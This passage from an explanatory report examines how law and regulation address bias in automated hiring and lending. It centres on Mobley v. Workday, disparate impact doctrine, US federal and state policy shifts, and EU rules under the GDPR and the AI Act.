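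Firms also learn what their examiners will accept. Lenders concentrate on race and sex, although the law covers several other attributes, and one interviewee said that some care more about giving a "credible performance" of looking for a better model than about finding one. The interviewees were describing their own industry, and the researchers did not measure whether lending became fairer.

How much inspections push lenders to test for bias also depends on who runs the regulator. Since the interviews, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that it will no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. If lenders kept testing because they feared examiners, some may now test less.

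### Looking for problems before anyone complains

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* reports a trial of a more voluntary approach, borrowed from safety engineering, at a private machinery company and a public university. Two analysts interviewed personnel staff at each organisation and mapped its hiring process. They then looked for points where a candidate might be treated unfairly, rated how serious and how likely each problem was, and proposed changes to the procedure.

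They listed 15 hazards at the company and 14 at the university. Some involved software, such as job adverts in which generative AI might repeat stereotypes, but many did not. An audit of a scoring model would have missed two of the company's hazards: it sometimes hired internal candidates without comparing them with anyone else, and its managers might judge the last CV in a pile differently from the first because they were tired.

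The analysts first worked separately. At the company, one found 9 of the 15 hazards and the other found 13. At the university, the figures were 9 and 11 out of 14. An organisation that gives this job to one person should therefore expect to miss several problems.

The university's personnel managers rejected the analysts' claim that nobody was responsible for overseeing recruitment, because a personnel manager already had to approve every professorship procedure. They also pointed out that the map left out informal and exceptional cases, where unfair treatment might be hardest to see. They were more enthusiastic about asking committee members to write down their own assessment of each candidate before the discussion starts, so that quieter members have a say.

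The evidence for the method is still slight. Only three personnel staff and no job applicants took part, and the feedback session at the company lasted half an hour. The researchers asked whether the proposed changes were feasible, but did not follow up to see whether the organisations adopted them or hired more fairly.

Staff sometimes agreed that a problem existed but rejected the solution. The company's representative called it "super realistic" that the layout of a CV could sway a manager, but refused to introduce a standard application form because it would feel like policing candidates at the first contact. This is a reasonable concern for a firm that prides itself on a personal approach. An assistant could perhaps copy each candidate's qualifications into a common format instead, before the managers read them.

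## Who is legally answerable for a biased automated decision?

The machinery company was free to turn down the analysts' proposals. A company has more reason to correct a bias if ignoring it could cost money, but when software helps to reject an applicant, it isn't obvious who should pay. The vendor built the model, the employer bought it and a recruiter followed its recommendation. American courts are slowly answering part of this question in Mobley v. Workday, but no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

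### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Another came from Hewlett Packard, for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

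His record is suggestive but proves little. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that in 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through the software and made more than 27 million offers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. If the chance were 2% each time, 13% of people would. His record was still enough for the suit to go ahead, because a court has to assume at the start of a case that the plaintiff's account is true.

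### When a vendor counts as an employer

American law forbids discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California partly agreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because the plaintiff, Mobley, had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that a company can become an agent by taking over something employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses people or software to do it.

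Many vendors would still not be liable. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet software has taken no part in the decision. Mobley alleges that Workday's software does take part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also tested Workday's argument on a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know about the screening, so they have not discriminated on purpose, and nobody would be liable if the vendor could not be.

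In June 2026 she went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. People who live and apply for jobs outside California can also use that law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

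Recruiters have the least to fear personally. The federal appeals court that covers California decided in 1993 that individual supervisors are not liable under the main employment discrimination statutes. It expected an employer that has to pay damages to correct its own staff. If Nadia's insurer were in California, responsibility might fall like this:

| What happened | Who did it | Who could be liable |
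|---|---|---|
| The model learned to penalise a long journey to work | Vendor | Vendor as agent, and the insurer |
| The insurer interviewed nobody above a score of 0.40 | Head of recruitment | Insurer, and the vendor if its scores caused the disparity |
| The recruiter followed the red mark | Recruiter | Insurer |
| (If it had happened) staff filtered applicants by age in a spreadsheet | Insurer's staff | Insurer alone |

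The arguments will be about the second row. Workday's customers can switch features on or off and configure them, so a disparity could come from the model, the settings or both. Lin has left the question of which to a later stage. In *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, Strydom (2026) advises employers to make sure they can show which AI features they turned on, which criteria they set and why.

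### Discrimination that nobody intended

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated deliberately. Under the precedents that bind her, a company can know that its practice hurts a group without intending the harm. Mobley's remaining federal claims rely on disparate impact, which requires no intent. Without that doctrine, Nadia would have almost no case, because nobody at the insurer meant to disadvantage her group.

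Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers race and sex discrimination at work, the argument has three steps. The applicant first shows that a specific practice causes a significantly worse result for a protected group. Here the practice would be the insurer's scoring tool, which sent a much smaller share of group B than of group A to interview. The insurer can then defend the tool as job-related and consistent with business necessity, perhaps by proving that it predicts who will leave. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the insurer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve it equally well. The alternative model described earlier would help the applicant at this step, because it was just as accurate and sent more of group B to interview.

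This last step fits the view that bias is a fault engineers can measure and correct. Under the step before it, an employer may be able to justify a prediction that is accurate only because people's lives are unequal, which will disappoint anyone who thinks the causes of bias lie in society.

Age claims are harder to win. The employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court said in 2005 that this defence can succeed even if a less harmful method existed. Nadia, who is 52, could therefore use the alternative model to argue about her ethnicity but not about her age. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims about age at all. Workday relied on those decisions in January 2026, but Lin rejected the argument on March 6. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks it was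 never a good argument because so many courts and regulations contradict it. A higher court could still side with Workday, and the largest part of the lawsuit is about age.

The case has also tested how far the law covers discrimination through proxies. One plaintiff, who has had cancer and asthma, at first lost her disability claim because she had not alleged that the software could detect either condition. She then argued that hiring tools can detect medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. Lin allowed the revised claim to proceed in June.

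### Fifteen thousand people and no ages

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other older applicants to join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications, did not recommend them, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. The order excludes people whom an employer screened out using only its own criteria.

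Workday objected that such people have little in common, since they differ in their qualifications, how often they applied and how often they were rejected. Lin answered that they share one question, whether the AI puts older applicants at a disadvantage, and that being made to compete on unequal terms is itself an injury. Members can therefore ask a court to stop the practice without showing that they would have been hired, though they might have to show this to collect damages. Lin was applying a lenient standard, and the only immediate consequence was that people would be told about the suit.

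More than 15,000 people joined the group suing Workday. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group and to refuse the plaintiffs' separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that the three disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data.

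It also notes that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a rejection through Workday as a sign of biased software. It isn't evidence that the software is fair, because most job applications fail at any employer, and people who kept failing had the most reason to join the case.

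Better evidence would be the scores and ages of many applicants, but the plaintiffs have had trouble getting it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Workday now points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, since the data they obtained contain no ages. In 2025 Lin had suggested getting round part of this problem by estimating age from graduation years, which software could also use to disfavour older people.

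The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members will have to pursue their claims individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few people will sue a software company alone over a job they may not have got anyway.

### Washington withdraws

The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, but it has since deleted the guidance on algorithms that it cited. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a federal memo of June 2026 argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title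 VII.

The order's main argument is that employers who fear being sued over a statistical gap will hire by race to avoid the gap, which is itself discrimination. The argument has some merit, since a cautious employer might rather close the gap than pay for an expensive defence. But the law does not require employers to close it. They can keep the practice that causes the gap if the practice is necessary and nobody can point to a better one.

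A president also cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so private plaintiffs can still use it. Lin approved the age group 23 days after the order. Enforcement has still weakened, because it now depends much more on individuals, who may never learn that software scored them. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) lists this lack of awareness as one likely reason why there are few such suits, along with the difficulty of suing over new technology.

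Some states have moved the other way. Since October 1, 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest rule on employers' liability in any state, which seems overstated, because employers could not normally escape liability by delegating their decisions anyway. The rule is useful because it settles early on that the employer is answerable for the whole decision, whatever part the software played. People who see fairness as a property of the decision process would want this. Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, and to forbid the use of postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. That ban might not cover Nadia's distance from work, which would be calculated from a postcode but is not one itself.

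Another suit, Kistler v. Eightfold AI, does not depend on proving discrimination. The issue is whether a company that scores job applicants owes them the same duties as one that sells credit reports or background checks. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and dispute what is in those reports. If the Act applied to the insurer's vendor, Nadia could find out that her commute had counted against her and explain that she was moving.

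### Europe's rules on people and data

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. A company may still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

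Two court rulings in 2023 made it harder for companies to get round this by having an employee approve every decision. In a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. The EU's Court of Justice then held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, itself made an automated decision when it calculated a person's score, if lenders relied heavily on that score to decide. Like Lin's agency theory, this ruling applies to the company that supplies the score. The insurer's vendor could not safely rely on the recruiter's power to overrule the red mark if the recruiter hardly ever used it.

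Article 22 addresses fairness through procedure and does not require anyone to compare results between groups. A company could comply fully even if its reviewers passed on most of the software's bias, as the participants in the CV experiment did.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that deal with bias more directly. Besides banning a few practices outright, it classes software for recruitment, credit scoring and several other uses as high-risk. For these systems, it requires technical fixes from vendors and a better process from deployers. Vendors must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and help those people stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Deployers must assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it, and tell people when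 a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Regulators can fine companies that break the rules, but the Act does not give a rejected applicant a right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but abandoned it in 2025. Applicants who want damages for discrimination therefore depend largely on national equality law.

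Germans disagree about whether their anti-discrimination law adequately covers automated decisions. The General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 already forbids neutral-looking practices that disadvantage protected groups without good reason, and on one reading it makes no difference whether an employer applies them by hand or by software. Indra Spiecker and Emanuel Towfigh, two law professors, argued in a 2023 opinion for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency that this leaves too much in doubt. They wanted the Act to mention automated decisions explicitly, require users of such systems to disclose more about them, and allow associations to sue. At present an applicant has to produce evidence that suggests discrimination before the employer must disprove it, which is difficult for someone who has received only a two-line rejection email.

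The explicit wording is probably the less important half of that proposal. Lin found that existing American law covered Workday, but more than two years later the plaintiffs were still trying to get the data.

### Whether liability changes conduct

The best evidence that legal pressure changes what organisations do comes from outside hiring. Meta corrected its housing adverts under a settlement, and American lenders keep testing teams because examiners may visit. New York City's audit law for hiring tools has achieved much less.

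The Workday case is mainly evidence of what lawyers now recommend, and some of their advice is discouraging. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. When the plaintiffs asked for the test data, Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and the purpose of the tests was legal advice. Maatman and colleagues conclude in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that companies should have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential.

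A company that follows this advice may well fix any bias it finds, but its customers may not learn how the tool performed, and a rejected applicant almost certainly won't. Fear of liability could therefore lead to more testing but less public knowledge of the results. Bussing, also writing for employers, recommends monitoring who gets hired from each protected group and correcting any problems, arguing that this costs less than a lawsuit. That advice is better for applicants, and it would be easier to follow if the law gave companies some credit for publishing a bad result and repairing the model.
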